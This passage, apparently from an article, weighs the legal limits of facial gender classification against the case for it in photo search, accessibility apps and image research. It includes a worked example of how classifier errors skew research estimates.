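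Other laws apply alongside the AI Act, and the Commission stresses that a system's classification under the Act doesn't make its use lawful under data protection law. Outside Europe, regulators and courts have so far mostly relied on general laws in the known disputes. Canadian commissioners applied privacy law to cameras in shopping centres and snack machines. In the case of the Giggle app, an Australian court applied discrimination law to the owner's decision, not the software's.

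### The case for keeping the feature

Amazon defends facial analysis mainly as a way to find pictures. AWS wrote in 2019 that customers usually use attributes such as gender, glasses or a moustache to search a catalogue of photographs. A picture editor looking for a photograph of a woman on a bicycle can quickly skip a wrong result, but the errors still matter to the people whose pictures never appear. If the software labels a fifth of Black women "male", editors who search for women will see fewer Black women.

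Blind people have a stronger claim to the feature. Sighted people form an impression of a stranger's gender at a glance, and an app that omits this gives blind users less information than sighted people get. Microsoft accepted this argument when it made its exception for Seeing AI.

The best case for gender labels is research on how images represent people. Pew Research Center built its classifier to study pictures in online searches and news posts. Girrbach and colleagues labelled about 200 million human figures in LAION-400M, which let them measure how often captions about crime accompany pictures of men. Researchers could not ask the people in those pictures their gender or label them all by hand. Such studies also need perceived gender, because they examine what viewers see. If every vendor and researcher gave up gender labels, such imbalances would be much harder to detect.

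Classification errors can distort the results even in research. Suppose that women are 20% of the firefighters in a collection of photographs, and that a classifier labels 98% of the men correctly but only 70% of the women, because it has learned to associate helmets with men. Its labels will put the share of women at 16%, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the whole shortage to the photographers. The researcher can correct this by having several people label a random sample of the firefighters and calculating the classifier's recall for that occupation. Such research doesn't require vendors to sell gender labels to every shop and app. Pew trained its own models, and a vendor could restrict access to approved research projects, as Microsoft does by requiring customers to apply before they can use its face recognition.
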